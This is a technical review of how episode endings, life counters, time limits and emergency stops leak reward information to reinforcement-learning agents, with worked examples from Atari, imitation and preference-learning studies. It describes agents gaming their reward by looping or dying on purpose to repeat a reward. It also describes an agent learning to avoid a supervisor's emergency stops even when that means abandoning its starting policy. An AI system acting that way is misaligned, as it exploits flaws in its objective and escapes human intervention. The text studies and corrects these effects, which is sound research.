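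The upper one, the value tag, shows the current reward. Pattern 10 means 0, pattern 11 means 1, and pattern 12 means −1. This is not enough if two rewards of 1 arrive in a row, because the camera could have photographed the same reward twice. The lower one, the change tag, therefore moves to the next of patterns 15, 16 and 17 whenever a non-zero reward arrives, and returns to 15 after 17. If it starts at 15, a short sequence looks like this:

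| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value tag | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Change tag | 15 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 15 |

The change tag moves from 16 to 17, which shows that the second 1 is a new reward. The tag stays the same when no reward arrives.

If the agent's network could see these tags, they would leak the reward even more clearly than a score does. The software prevents this by decoding the tags separately and passing the reward to the algorithm as a number. It then crops the camera image to the game screen and gives the network only that part. Javed and colleagues trained agents on six games this way, with four or five runs per game and about 145 hours of play in total. The agents learned in every game, and nobody had to intervene.

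The crop removes the tags but not the score that the game displays, and Javed and colleagues do not mention masking it. This matters little in their experiments because the algorithm receives the true reward anyway, but it could matter for agents that generate some of their own rewards. Carmack's notes suggest that an agent driven by artificial curiosity might learn to read the score digits as a source of reward. A researcher who wanted to test reward learning on the same robot would also have to black out the score inside the cropped image.

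## Life counters and episode ends when reward is withheld

Blacking out the score still leaves other signs of success and failure. The screen shows the remaining lives, the emulator can report each lost life to the learning algorithm, and the episode ends at game over. Although none of these gives the reward directly, the end of an episode changes the return much as a reward does, and an agent that gets no other feedback from the game can learn a good deal of the task from it.

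### Why an ending acts as a reward

Suppose every step earns the same reward c, whatever the agent does. If play never ends, the return is

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

If play ends after n steps and the ending is worth 0, the return is c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). In the endless game every policy earns the same, so the agent has nothing to learn. Once episodes can end, the return depends on n, and the agent can influence n. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

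| Steps until the end | c = 1 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.6 | −9.6 |
| 100 | 63.4 | −63.4 |
| 500 | 99.3 | −99.3 |
| Never | 100 | −100 |

An agent with c = 1 gives up 100 by dying at once, so it learns to stay alive, while an agent with c = −1 gains 100 and learns to end the episode as fast as it can. This amount depends on the discount factor, and is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. The incentive is also weaker when death is further in the future. Surviving forever is worth only 0.7 more than surviving for 500 steps, which is about half a minute of Atari play at 15 decisions a second.

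This matters for intrinsic rewards, which the learning software computes itself, such as a bonus for novelty. If such a reward is always positive, the agent learns to survive, and if it is always negative, the agent learns to end the episode quickly, whatever the designer meant the reward to measure.

The incentive disappears if the algorithm bootstraps across the reset. The first state of the next episode is then worth c/(1 − γ), like every other state, so the target for the fatal step is c + γc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ), the same as for a step the agent survives.

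### When the number of lives matters

If an agent scores 20 points per life on average and begins each new life with the same prospects, losing the first of three lives reduces its expected score from 60 to 40, and losing the second reduces it from 40 to 20. Each death lowers the expected score by 20 points, so the number of lives left does not affect how much risk is worth taking. A fixed penalty of 20 points per death would produce the same behaviour, and the disappearance of a life icon only shows when that penalty applies.

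Suppose a treasure worth 100 points lies behind a hazard. The agent can take a long way round, which is worth 80 after discounting, or run into the hazard and restart on the far side with one life fewer. Running into the hazard is worth nearly 100 with two lives left, but nothing with one. The life count is therefore part of the true state, and an agent that cannot see it suffers from state aliasing.

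### Treating each lost life as an ending

At game over, emulation stops until the software sends a reset command, according to Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. After an earlier death the game continues, so a learning algorithm can give that death little weight. If an agent earns 1 point per step and a death interrupts play for 30 steps, it loses about 26 of its 100 discounted points. Only the last death removes all 100, and it may be too far off to affect the current estimate. Machado and colleagues acknowledge that agents often struggle to learn the significance of a lost life when episodes end only at game over.

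The 2015 version of DQN therefore treated every lost life as the end of an episode during training, although evaluation episodes still lasted the whole game. This gives the right values in the first example above, where a life is worth 20, death is worth 0, and the difference is the reward the agent actually loses by dying. In the treasure example, however, the algorithm wrongly values running into the hazard at 0 even when the agent has a life to spare.

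*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) compared ending training episodes at each lost life with ending them only when the game was over. In Breakout, the agent trained with life-loss endings improved much faster. The other agent reached similar scores about halfway through training, but with much higher variance. In Seaquest, the agent with life-loss endings did significantly better throughout. Roderick and colleagues call the practice essential for matching the published DQN results, though the original DQN paper barely mentioned it. Their software interface did not report the number of lives, so they had to modify it.

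They attribute the benefit to the sign of the reward. Almost all Atari games give only positive rewards, so assigning zero value to the end of a life teaches the agent to avoid death at all costs. They consider this reasonable because human players assume the same thing, and they can hardly imagine a game in which the best policy would lose a life. But they object that the first state of each new "episode" now depends on earlier play. A Breakout player who has broken many bricks, for example, begins the next life with fewer bricks. They also object that the signal gives the agent strong extra information that would be missing in settings such as real-world robotics.

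Treating a lost life as the end of an episode can do harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a maze of deadly rooms for rare rewards. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) trained an agent with a novelty bonus on the game for 200 million frames, with random action repeats. It averaged 142.50 points with the life-loss signal and 1,127.05 without it, with best scores of 500 and 3,600 respectively. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, and they list the same average, 273.70, for both conditions in the deterministic game, which may be a copying error. Still, the eightfold difference is large, and their explanation fits the treasure example. They say that losing a life in this game, and in most games, is very different from starting again.

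*Dopamine* compares ending episodes when a life is lost with ending them at game over. Over five runs, it finds that the choice can change reported scores dramatically, though less for DQN than for its successors. Life-loss endings helped in some of the simpler games. The published versions of DQN and three successors all used life-loss endings, so a newer agent that used game-over endings could look worse than its predecessors for reasons unrelated to its algorithm.

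Machado and colleagues recommend using only the game-over signal. They argue that researchers should minimise game-specific information and that the benefit of the lives signal is questionable. The second reason is weaker than the first, given the results in Breakout and Seaquest. *Dopamine* follows the recommendation by default, but the older practice persists. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a lost life ends the episode for the network that estimates task value, while the final score comes from a full game. The experiments do follow Machado and colleagues' advice on random action repeats.

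How an episode ends can affect an agent's score even when nobody is training it. If an evaluation stops at game over, surviving longer gives a model more chances to score in some games, so a short instruction about survival can change both its behaviour and its result. *AtariBench* (2026), a test of how well vision-language models play Atari games, therefore gives each model 30 seconds of play and restarts the game immediately if it ends early. This also reduced the variation between runs in both games the researchers checked.

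### Curiosity without an end signal

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents without any reward from the environment. A network predicts features of the next observation from the current observation and the chosen action, and the agent's reward is the squared prediction error. Because this reward is never negative, it would favour survival in every game if the end of an episode were worth zero, and in many games survival brings points.

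The researchers removed the "done" signal because, they argue, it often leaks information about the true reward, and many Atari games "become too simple" if it stays. For example, they say an artificial reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in Breakout, because keeping the ball in play also breaks bricks. They do not report scores for this reward, so readers cannot tell how many games it would work for.

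Without the signal, the algorithm always bootstraps, and a death is just another transition. The agents still learned to play. Burda and colleagues tested 48 Atari games and compared the agents' game scores with random play:

| Features that the network predicts | Games in which the agent beat random play |
|---|---|
| Learned by inferring the agent's action from two successive observations | 75% |
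| Produced by a fixed random network | 70% |

In some games, curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the real reward, but in others, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they scored worse than random play. The researchers suggest that seeking novelty so often raises the score because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next.

The agents also learned to avoid death, even though no signal marked it, because dying returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, each broken brick makes the pattern in the wall more complicated, and losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. The agent could therefore still learn about game over from the reset after the signal was removed, but the penalty now depended on how predictable the start was rather than on a zero in the update rule.

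*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compares agents whose return is cut to zero at game over with agents whose return continues past it. Both played Montezuma's Revenge for a reward based on the novelty of each observation, and the agents with the continuing return found more rooms. With γ = 0.999, one run found 21 rooms, and four of the five runs reached a best return of 6,700, even though the agents never received the game's reward. This is good evidence that a zero at game over changes exploration, but it does not measure how much of the score in other games comes from the end signal.

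The researchers explain the result with the example of a player who tries a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If a failed attempt reduces all her future returns to zero, she may become too cautious to try. In reality, failing only means she has to replay the beginning of the game, which no longer interests her.

Continuing the return past game over is risky for the game's own reward, however. An agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. Burda and colleagues therefore estimated two values. One covers novelty and continues past game over, and the other covers the game's reward and stops there. Because returns are sums, the agent can add the two estimates:

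V = V_E + V_I.

Here V_E is the value of the game's reward and V_I is the value of novelty. When the agent received both rewards, it still reached more rooms if the novelty reward continued past game over, but the difference was smaller and the average game score was similar. The researchers think the game's reward helped preserve useful behaviour.

### Preference learning in one continuous episode

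Episode ends cause a further problem when the reward is learned from human preferences. The preference formula compares the total predicted reward of two clips of equal length. Adding a constant b to every step of a 25-step clip adds 25b to both totals, so the predicted preference does not change. The labels therefore cannot determine whether an average step is worth slightly more or less than zero. Christiano and colleagues set the constant by shifting the predicted rewards to a mean of zero.

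If the end of an episode had a value of zero, this arbitrary constant could determine whether the agent tries to survive or die. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues scaled the predicted rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an offset of 0.05 per step adds up to about 5 over a long episode, which is 100 times the standard deviation of a single step's reward.

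Christiano and colleagues removed or hid episode endings to keep them from leaking information about the task. In the robotics tasks, the original software ended an episode when, for example, the robot fell over. They replaced this ending with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which the agent had to learn from the comparisons. In Atari, the game still reset after game over, but the learning algorithm received no signals for lost lives or episode ends, so it treated all play as one continuous episode.

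The labels still carried some information about deaths. In experiments with synthetic feedback, the researchers replaced episode ends with a penalty in every game except Pong. They do not explain the exception, but a likely reason is that Pong already subtracts a point whenever the opponent scores, whereas most other games subtract no points for a death.

The human judges received similar instructions, which described getting shot in Beam Rider as very bad and any clip showing a death as definitely bad. They were also told to ignore how many lives each agent had left, so every death counted equally in the labels, even when the number of lives left would change how much risk was worth taking. The reward model still had to learn to recognize deaths from the images, which an end signal would have made unnecessary.

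The paper's appendix is not entirely consistent about life loss. One passage describes withholding the life-loss signal, but a later list of standard Atari settings includes "life loss ending an episode". The list may describe only the usual setup or the agents trained on the true reward. The researchers did not run a version with the episode endings left in, so their results do not show how much the signal would have helped.

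### Hiding endings from agents that receive the reward

Removing the end signal can also make learning harder, because the algorithm uses it to compute values. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, hid the signal from four algorithms but kept the resets. All four still received the true reward, so the experiment measures how useful the signal is for learning values, not how much it reveals to an agent without a reward.

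The first task was Catch, in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to perfect play. A2C and PPO are common methods that train a policy alongside a value estimate, and Disco103 is a learning rule that an automated search produced. Each result summarises 18 runs:

| Algorithm | Signal present | Signal hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.996 | 0.001 |
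| PPO | 0.985 | 0.738 |
| DQN | 0.928 | 0.932 |
| Disco103 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

A2C learned nothing without the signal. PPO's result varied widely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 0.85. The results for DQN and Disco103 hardly changed.

Luo then added artificial end signals at fixed intervals. A2C scored 0.996 with a signal every 7 steps, 0.992 with one every 29 steps and about 0 with one every 100 steps. The 7-step figures match the original ones to the last printed digit, presumably because an episode of Catch lasts seven steps and the artificial signal coincided with the real one. The 29-step result is more surprising, since most of those signals did not mark a real ending.

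The size of the values may explain this. With the true signal, no state in Catch is worth more than 1. When the signal is hidden, the state just before a catch is worth 1/(1 − 0.997⁷), or about 48, for a perfect player with A2C's discount factor of 0.997. An artificial ending every 29 steps limits the total to five catches, and one every 100 steps limits it to fifteen. A2C also scored only 0.002 in a separate test, when Luo multiplied the rewards by 1,000, but a version that normalises its values scored 0.996. Luo did not test normalisation with the signal hidden.

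A2C also failed in a version of Catch that has no episode endings. The ball bounces back and the paddle stays where it is, so play continues indefinitely. Over 12 runs per algorithm, A2C scored 0.006, DQN 0.769 and Disco103 0.939. This suggests that A2C failed with these settings because of the unending returns, not because it lacked information about resets.

The effects were much smaller in a simplified version of Breakout from MinAtar, a set of small grid games based on Atari. The table gives the average reward per step, again from 18 runs per algorithm:

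| Algorithm | Signal present | Signal hidden | Paired change | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.0847 | 0.0777 | −0.0072 | −0.0082 to −0.0067 |
| Disco103 | 0.0875 | 0.0841 | −0.0042 | −0.0056 to −0.0011 |
| PPO | 0.0843 | 0.0817 | −0.0030 | −0.0048 to −0.0017 |
| DQN | 0.0859 | 0.0835 | −0.0024 | −0.0029 to −0.0018 |

All four algorithms did about 3 to 8 percent worse without the signal. A2C's performance fell the most, but it still learned the game.

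## Episode ends as hidden reward in learning from demonstrations and emergency stops

If the end of an episode is assigned a value of zero, a constant reward encourages an agent to prolong the episode when the reward is positive and to finish quickly when it is negative. Many methods that learn from demonstrations generate rewards that are always positive or always negative, which biases the agent towards long or short episodes regardless of what the demonstrations contain. A method can therefore look good because its bias happens to suit the task.

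### Turning a discriminator into a reward

Adversarial imitation trains the agent's policy against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator receives a state and an action and outputs D(s, a), its estimate of the probability that the step came from the expert's demonstrations rather than from the agent. The agent earns more reward for steps with a higher D. The discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest behaviour, ideally until it can no longer tell the agent's steps from the expert's. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

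Three formulas for the reward are common:

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three rise with D, so they rank individual steps in the same order. But −log(1 − D) is always positive, so it favours long episodes even if no step looks like the expert's (survival bias). The reward log D is always negative, so it favours short episodes (termination bias).

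Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced both biases to the zero value of the ending. In their example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. An agent goes back once on the way, visiting 1, 2, 1, 2 and then the goal. The best possible discriminator compares how often a step occurs in the two sets of data:

D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_agent).

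The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of both sets, so D is ½ and the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so D is ⅔ and the reward is 1.10. The expert never steps back from 2 to 1, so that step earns 0. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

- direct route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- route with a loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

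The agent does better by wasting two steps. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms, but the base does not affect the comparison.)

A perfect discriminator would not solve the problem, as Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, showed. Suppose it gives a reward R for every expert action and 0 for any other. One step before the goal, the agent can finish and collect R, or it can alternate between a wrong action and an expert one forever. The second plan is worth

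γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²),

which exceeds R once γ is above 0.618. At γ = 0.99, it is worth 49.7R.

### High scores from the sign alone

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent could perform with the bias alone. They fixed an untrained discriminator's output at 0.5, so every step earned the same reward of 0.69 and the demonstrations had no influence. The task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward and the episode ends if it falls. The agent scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score. It also beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy directly to copy the expert's actions.

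Jena and colleagues found the opposite bias just as useful in a task that rewards speed. In an empty grid where episodes ended only at the goal, an agent given a constant negative reward of log 0.5 had a success rate of 100 percent, again without learning from the demonstrations.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that separates this bias from real imitation. Each task has three states. The agent always moves from the first state to the second, where it can either go back or enter the third state, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after ten steps. In EarlyTerm+ every step earns 1, so the agent should keep going, and in EarlyTerm− every step earns −1, so it should end the episode at the first chance.

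| Policy | Average steps | Return in EarlyTerm+ | Return in EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes back | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Chooses at random | 3.875 | 3.875 | −3.875 |
| Ends at the first chance | 2 | 2 | −2 |

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, an agent that always goes back scores 1 in EarlyTerm+ and −3.27 in EarlyTerm−. An agent that ends the episode immediately scores −0.31 in EarlyTerm+ and 1 in EarlyTerm−. A method has to do well on both tests to show that it has learned from the demonstrations.

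Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of the same algorithm, GAIL, with 15 training runs each. Two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random in EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. A researcher who used only one test would have ranked the implementations in the wrong order for the other.

A version of Christiano and colleagues' preference method also failed, for a different reason. It compares clips of equal length, which all have the same true reward in these tasks, so the comparisons contain no information. The reward model kept its random starting values, and the agent matched the expert in some runs and did no better than chance in others.

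Results on standard robot simulations fit the same explanation. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared reward formulas on six tasks, using five demonstrations and five training runs. On this scale, an expert scores about 1:

| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.101 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.966 | 0.020 | 0.324 |
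| Hopper | 1.007 | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| Walker2d | 1.069 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.101 | 1.104 | 1.105 |
| Reacher | 0.913 | 0.887 | 0.912 |

In the first four tasks, the episode ends if the robot falls or gets into a bad position. In HalfCheetah and Reacher, nothing the robot does can end the episode, and the three formulas perform almost equally. Wang concludes that the positive formula works well in typical control tasks. It does in these six, but the pattern suggests that it helps by discouraging falls, not by improving imitation. A positive reward is not always enough, however. The reward e^D, which is never below 1, scored only 0.562 in Hopper and −0.008 in Ant. Wang suspects that it gives too much reward for steps that look nothing like the expert's.

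### Learning a value for the ending

Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by letting the discriminator judge the ending too. They add an absorbing state after each true ending, in both the demonstrations and the agent's own data. An extra input is 1 in this state and 0 elsewhere, and all the other inputs are 0. The discriminator gives the absorbing state a reward r_a, which the agent collects forever. An episode that ends after a final reward r then has the target

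y = r + γr_a/(1 − γ)

instead of y = r. If experts often reach the ending and the agent rarely does, r_a rises and the agent learns to finish. If the agent falls over and the expert doesn't, r_a drops and the agent learns to stay upright.

The correction removes the advantage of looping in the three-state example. Suppose the discriminator outputs 0.5 for the absorbing state and the other rewards stay the same. The absorbing state is then worth 0.693/(1 − 0.99), or about 69.3. The direct route reaches it after two steps, for a total return of 69.7, and the loop reaches it after four, for a total of 69.0. The direct route now has the higher return because the agent spends the two saved steps in the absorbing state, which also gives reward.

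Kostrikov and colleagues tried calculating the infinite sum directly, but found this much less stable than learning the value step by step. *LS-IQ* (2023), a later method, does calculate it directly, using a fixed high reward for endings in the expert's data and a fixed low reward for endings in the agent's.

The correction worked on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another as quickly as possible. With the positive reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, but it learned quickly with the full corrected method. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), a large comparison of design choices, also found that without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) did much better than the alternatives in tasks with variable episode lengths. With absorbing states, log D − log(1 − D) did best in every task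 with computer-generated demonstrations, and log D was only slightly behind.

Other remedies depend on knowing whether an ending means success or failure. For robot tasks that end only on success, *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes subtracting the largest possible reward from every step, so that the total is always negative and the robot has a reason to finish. The same shift would backfire if the robot could also end the episode by dropping the object. The method in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) gives every ending a deliberately low value, which makes sense when endings are failures.

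### Neutral rewards and several kinds of ending

Many tasks can end in both success and failure. Jena and colleagues recommend log D − log(1 − D) for these, and call it a neutral reward because it can be positive or negative. With a perfect discriminator, an expert action earns R and any other action earns −R. One step before the goal, finishing is worth R, while looping is worth

−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ),

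which is negative for any γ. Ending the episode the wrong way also costs R, so neither kind of bias pays.

They tested this on five grid tasks. Empty and DoorKey end only at the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door first, but opening the blue one ends the episode either way. In DistShift, the episode ends at the goal or in lava. The table gives success rates from 20 episodes in each of three training runs:

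| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant log 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Agents with the positive reward always played until the time limit. The absorbing-state method succeeded in 26 percent of GoToDoor episodes, about what an agent would get by walking to the nearest door. Its weakness is that every ending leads to the same absorbing state. If that state is worth 69 points and the step before it at most a few, opening the wrong door is almost as good as opening the right one. However, Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the method, which used a different learning algorithm from the original.

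The neutral reward's lead over log D is less certain. In GoToDoor the lead is about two episodes out of 60, and three training runs are few for judging a difference this small.

The neutral reward also depends on the discriminator rating some of the agent's steps as expert-like. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so D is low for nearly all of its steps early in training. At D = 0.1, each step gives a reward of −2.20, and the agent learns to end the episode before it learns to imitate. This would explain why the neutral reward failed in Hopper and Walker2d in Wang's experiments but worked on the grids, where finishing quickly was part of the task.

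### An agent that ends its own episodes

BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions such as "go to the yellow key", normally ends an episode when the agent succeeds. An agent that learns only from demonstrations should not receive this signal of success. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) therefore gave the agent a "Done" action and added it to the end of every demonstration. The agent had to learn from the demonstrations to recognize a completed task, and the episode ended when it chose "Done".

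They also gave the reward only once, at the end of the episode, partly to avoid survival bias. A discriminator with memory scored the whole sequence of steps. Extra steps added no reward, so the agent could not collect more by looping.

The researchers compared this with letting every episode run for the maximum number of steps:

| Task | Success with "Done" ending the episode | Success without |
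|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 99.7% | 63.8% |
| Pick up an object at a described location | 99.2% | 47.3% |
| Put one object next to another | 99.6% | 15.9% |

Żołna and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to richer data, because shorter episodes let the agent attempt more tasks in the same number of steps. The comparison therefore mainly shows that short episodes are useful in practice, rather than how large any bias is.

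### Emergency stops marked as terminations

A robot's supervisor can also end an episode by pressing an emergency stop when the robot does something unacceptable. The robot can learn from the stop that something was wrong, but not what it should have done. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies how a robot can learn from such stops without ever receiving the true reward.

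The RIFT method starts from an imperfect policy, typically one trained to copy demonstrations. The reward is −1 at each step where the supervisor stops the robot and 0 otherwise. Other terms in the objective favour actions that are likely under the starting policy, with some variety among them. The agent should thus learn to avoid stops without losing the skills it started with. In the experiments, a well-trained policy acted as the supervisor and stopped the agent when the agent's action was much worse than the best one.

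The researchers ran a check on Lunar Lander, in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. They marked each emergency stop as a termination but set its reward to zero. With no penalty for stops, the agent should have kept its starting policy. Instead it learned to avoid stops, and its success rate at landing fell sharply.

The one-step target accounts for this. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the other terms in the objective give the next state a value of 20:

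| How the algorithm records the stop | Target without a stop | Target with a stop | Cost of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination, reward −1 | 19.8 | −1 | 20.8 |
| Termination, reward 0 | 19.8 | 0 | 19.8 |
| Truncation, reward −1 | 19.8 | 18.8 | 1 |
| Truncation, reward 0 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 0 |

An emergency stop penalizes the agent by ending the episode, as a lost life can, and removing the explicit penalty barely changes how much return the agent loses when it is stopped. The agent avoids stops even if it has to abandon the starting policy to do so.

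Pronovost and colleagues therefore treat a stop as a truncation, which changes the target from −e to −e + γV(s′). The lander would have kept flying if the supervisor had not intervened, so the target still includes the value of the next state, and the stop lowers the target by exactly the penalty the designer chose. The designer can then balance this penalty against staying close to the starting policy. The change also keeps the rules of the task the same with and without a supervisor, as the method's proofs require.

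Even correctly labeled stops give the agent incomplete information about the task. In one test, a simulated supervisor intervened only when a lander descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, an earlier method that only tries to avoid stops, learned to stay away from the ground. RIFT learned to land because its starting policy already contained some knowledge of the goal. RIFT also coped better when the supervisor reacted late. With no delay, RLIF landed successfully in 62 percent of episodes and RIFT in 99 percent. With a delay of 32 steps, RLIF's success rate fell to 1 percent, while RIFT's remained at 99 percent.

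A stop also prevents the agent from seeing what would have happened next, regardless of how the algorithm records the stop. Missed stops do little harm because they only weaken the average penalty. RIFT still succeeded 95 percent of the time when the supervisor missed 99 percent of the stops it should have made. Needless stops do more harm because they cut off data. When 99 percent of good episodes contained a needless stop, RIFT's success rate fell to 61 percent. The researchers did not test human supervisors, whose errors may be less regular.

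### Fixed-length episodes and their cost

Episode ends still leak information about the reward after the absorbing-state correction. According to the imitation library's documentation, the correction lets all algorithms exploit the information in the termination condition equally well. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill, and CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, a learner needs only one bit of information to solve the task, the sign of the reward.

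A crude fix is to make every episode the same length. If all episodes last T steps, adding a constant b to each reward adds b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the sign of b no longer favours any of them. The agent must continue after it falls or reaches the goal, and the discriminator receives the states that follow. In a fixed-length GoToDoor, for example, the discriminator could still distinguish an agent at the wrong door from an expert at the red one, whereas a single absorbing state hides this difference.

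By default, the imitation library raises an error if a user trains GAIL or a preference-based method on episodes of varying length. It allows them for behavioural cloning, which learns from individual steps and can't exploit the ending. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes versions of common robot tasks adapted so that episode boundaries don't reveal information about the reward. The observations in these versions contain everything needed to calculate the reward, since the learner can no longer infer a fall from the end of the episode.

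The main drawback of running every episode to its full length is slower training. If a robot falls after 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode, it may spend the other 950 on the floor, where its actions hardly matter. Ending the episode would let it try again immediately. Real robots pose a further problem, because a supervisor who presses an emergency stop cannot keep the episode running just to make the experiment fair.

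The documentation for the imitation library accepts variable-length episodes when the information revealed by the ending is trivial compared with the task. If a robot hand has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends when the robot falls over, the ending helps a little but reveals almost nothing about how to solve the cube. Researchers should still report that the agent had this information.

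## Time limits the agent cannot see, and how to correct for them

Running every episode for the same number of steps stops the ending from leaking the reward. But every episode then ends at a time limit, and the observation usually doesn't contain enough information for the agent to tell when the limit will arrive.

### One state, two targets

Pardo and colleagues picture a task with a limit of T steps as a stack of T copies of the same environment. Each action moves the agent to a state in the next copy, and any action in the last copy ends the episode. The agent's full state is its situation plus its place in the stack. If the observation leaves out the place in the stack, up to T different states look identical to the agent, a problem called state aliasing.

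If the learning algorithm treats the time limit as a termination, the target for a state is r on the last step and r + γv(s′) on any other. The agent cannot tell from the state which step will be the last, so its estimate settles somewhere between the two targets.

When an agent cannot see the time limit, how often the episode seems to end in a given state depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps, one in T of its steps from that state ends the episode. If it always leaves at once, the episode never ends there. The learned value of the state therefore differs, even though the state and the rules are the same. This breaks the Markov property, because what happens next depends on how long the agent took to reach the state.

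A simple case shows the size of the error. Suppose every step earns 1 and the agent visits a state equally often at every point of the episode. One visit in T then drops the future, and the estimate settles where

v = 1 + γ(1 − 1/T)v.

A hidden limit of T steps has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − 1/T). With γ = 0.99, the value estimate falls from 100 without a limit to 91 with a limit of 1,000 steps, 75 with 300 steps and 34 with 50 steps.

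### The Last Moment problem

Some tasks are impossible without a clock. In the smallest example from Pardo and colleagues, the agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B is a trap that costs 1 at every later step. With a limit of five steps and no discounting, the return depends only on when the agent jumps:

| Jumps on step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Never |
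|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best plan is to stay four times and then jump. This requires two different actions in the same state, and an agent that sees only "A" cannot tell when to switch. According to Pardo and colleagues, the best it can do is stay and earn nothing. This is true for limits of three steps or more. With a limit of two, an agent that jumps with probability one half at each step averages 0.25, because a jump on the first step earns 0 overall and a jump on the second earns 1.

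### Values that leak across a grid

In the Two-Goal Gridworld, a hidden time limit causes problems even though a good policy would not need a clock. One corner holds a goal worth 50 and the opposite corner holds a goal worth 20. Each move costs 1 and staying put is free. An episode starts in a random cell and ends at a goal or after three steps. The agent learns a table of values with γ = 0.99.

Next to the larger goal, one move earns 50 − 1 = 49 and ends the episode, so the limit makes no difference. Farther away, the agent has one, two or three steps left equally often. A third of its moves are therefore its last, and they yield a target of −1 with nothing added for the future. If v′ is the value of the next cell on the way to the goal, then

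v = ⅔(−1 + γv′) + ⅓(−1) = −1 + 0.66v′.

The table covers cells that are more than three steps from the smaller goal. It compares the resulting values with two correct answers, one for an agent with exactly three steps and one for an agent with no time limit.

| Moves from the larger goal | Learned without a clock | Correct with three steps left | Correct with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
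| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 44.6 |

From four moves away, no agent can reach the goal in time, so the best choice is to stay put and earn 0. But the cell has a learned value of 12.0, derived from its neighbour's value, which was itself derived from that of a cell nearer the goal. Staying put appears to be worth only 0.66 × 12.0 = 7.9, so the agent sets off, is penalised for three moves and runs out of time one square short. On a large enough grid, the learned values would stay positive up to seven moves from the goal.

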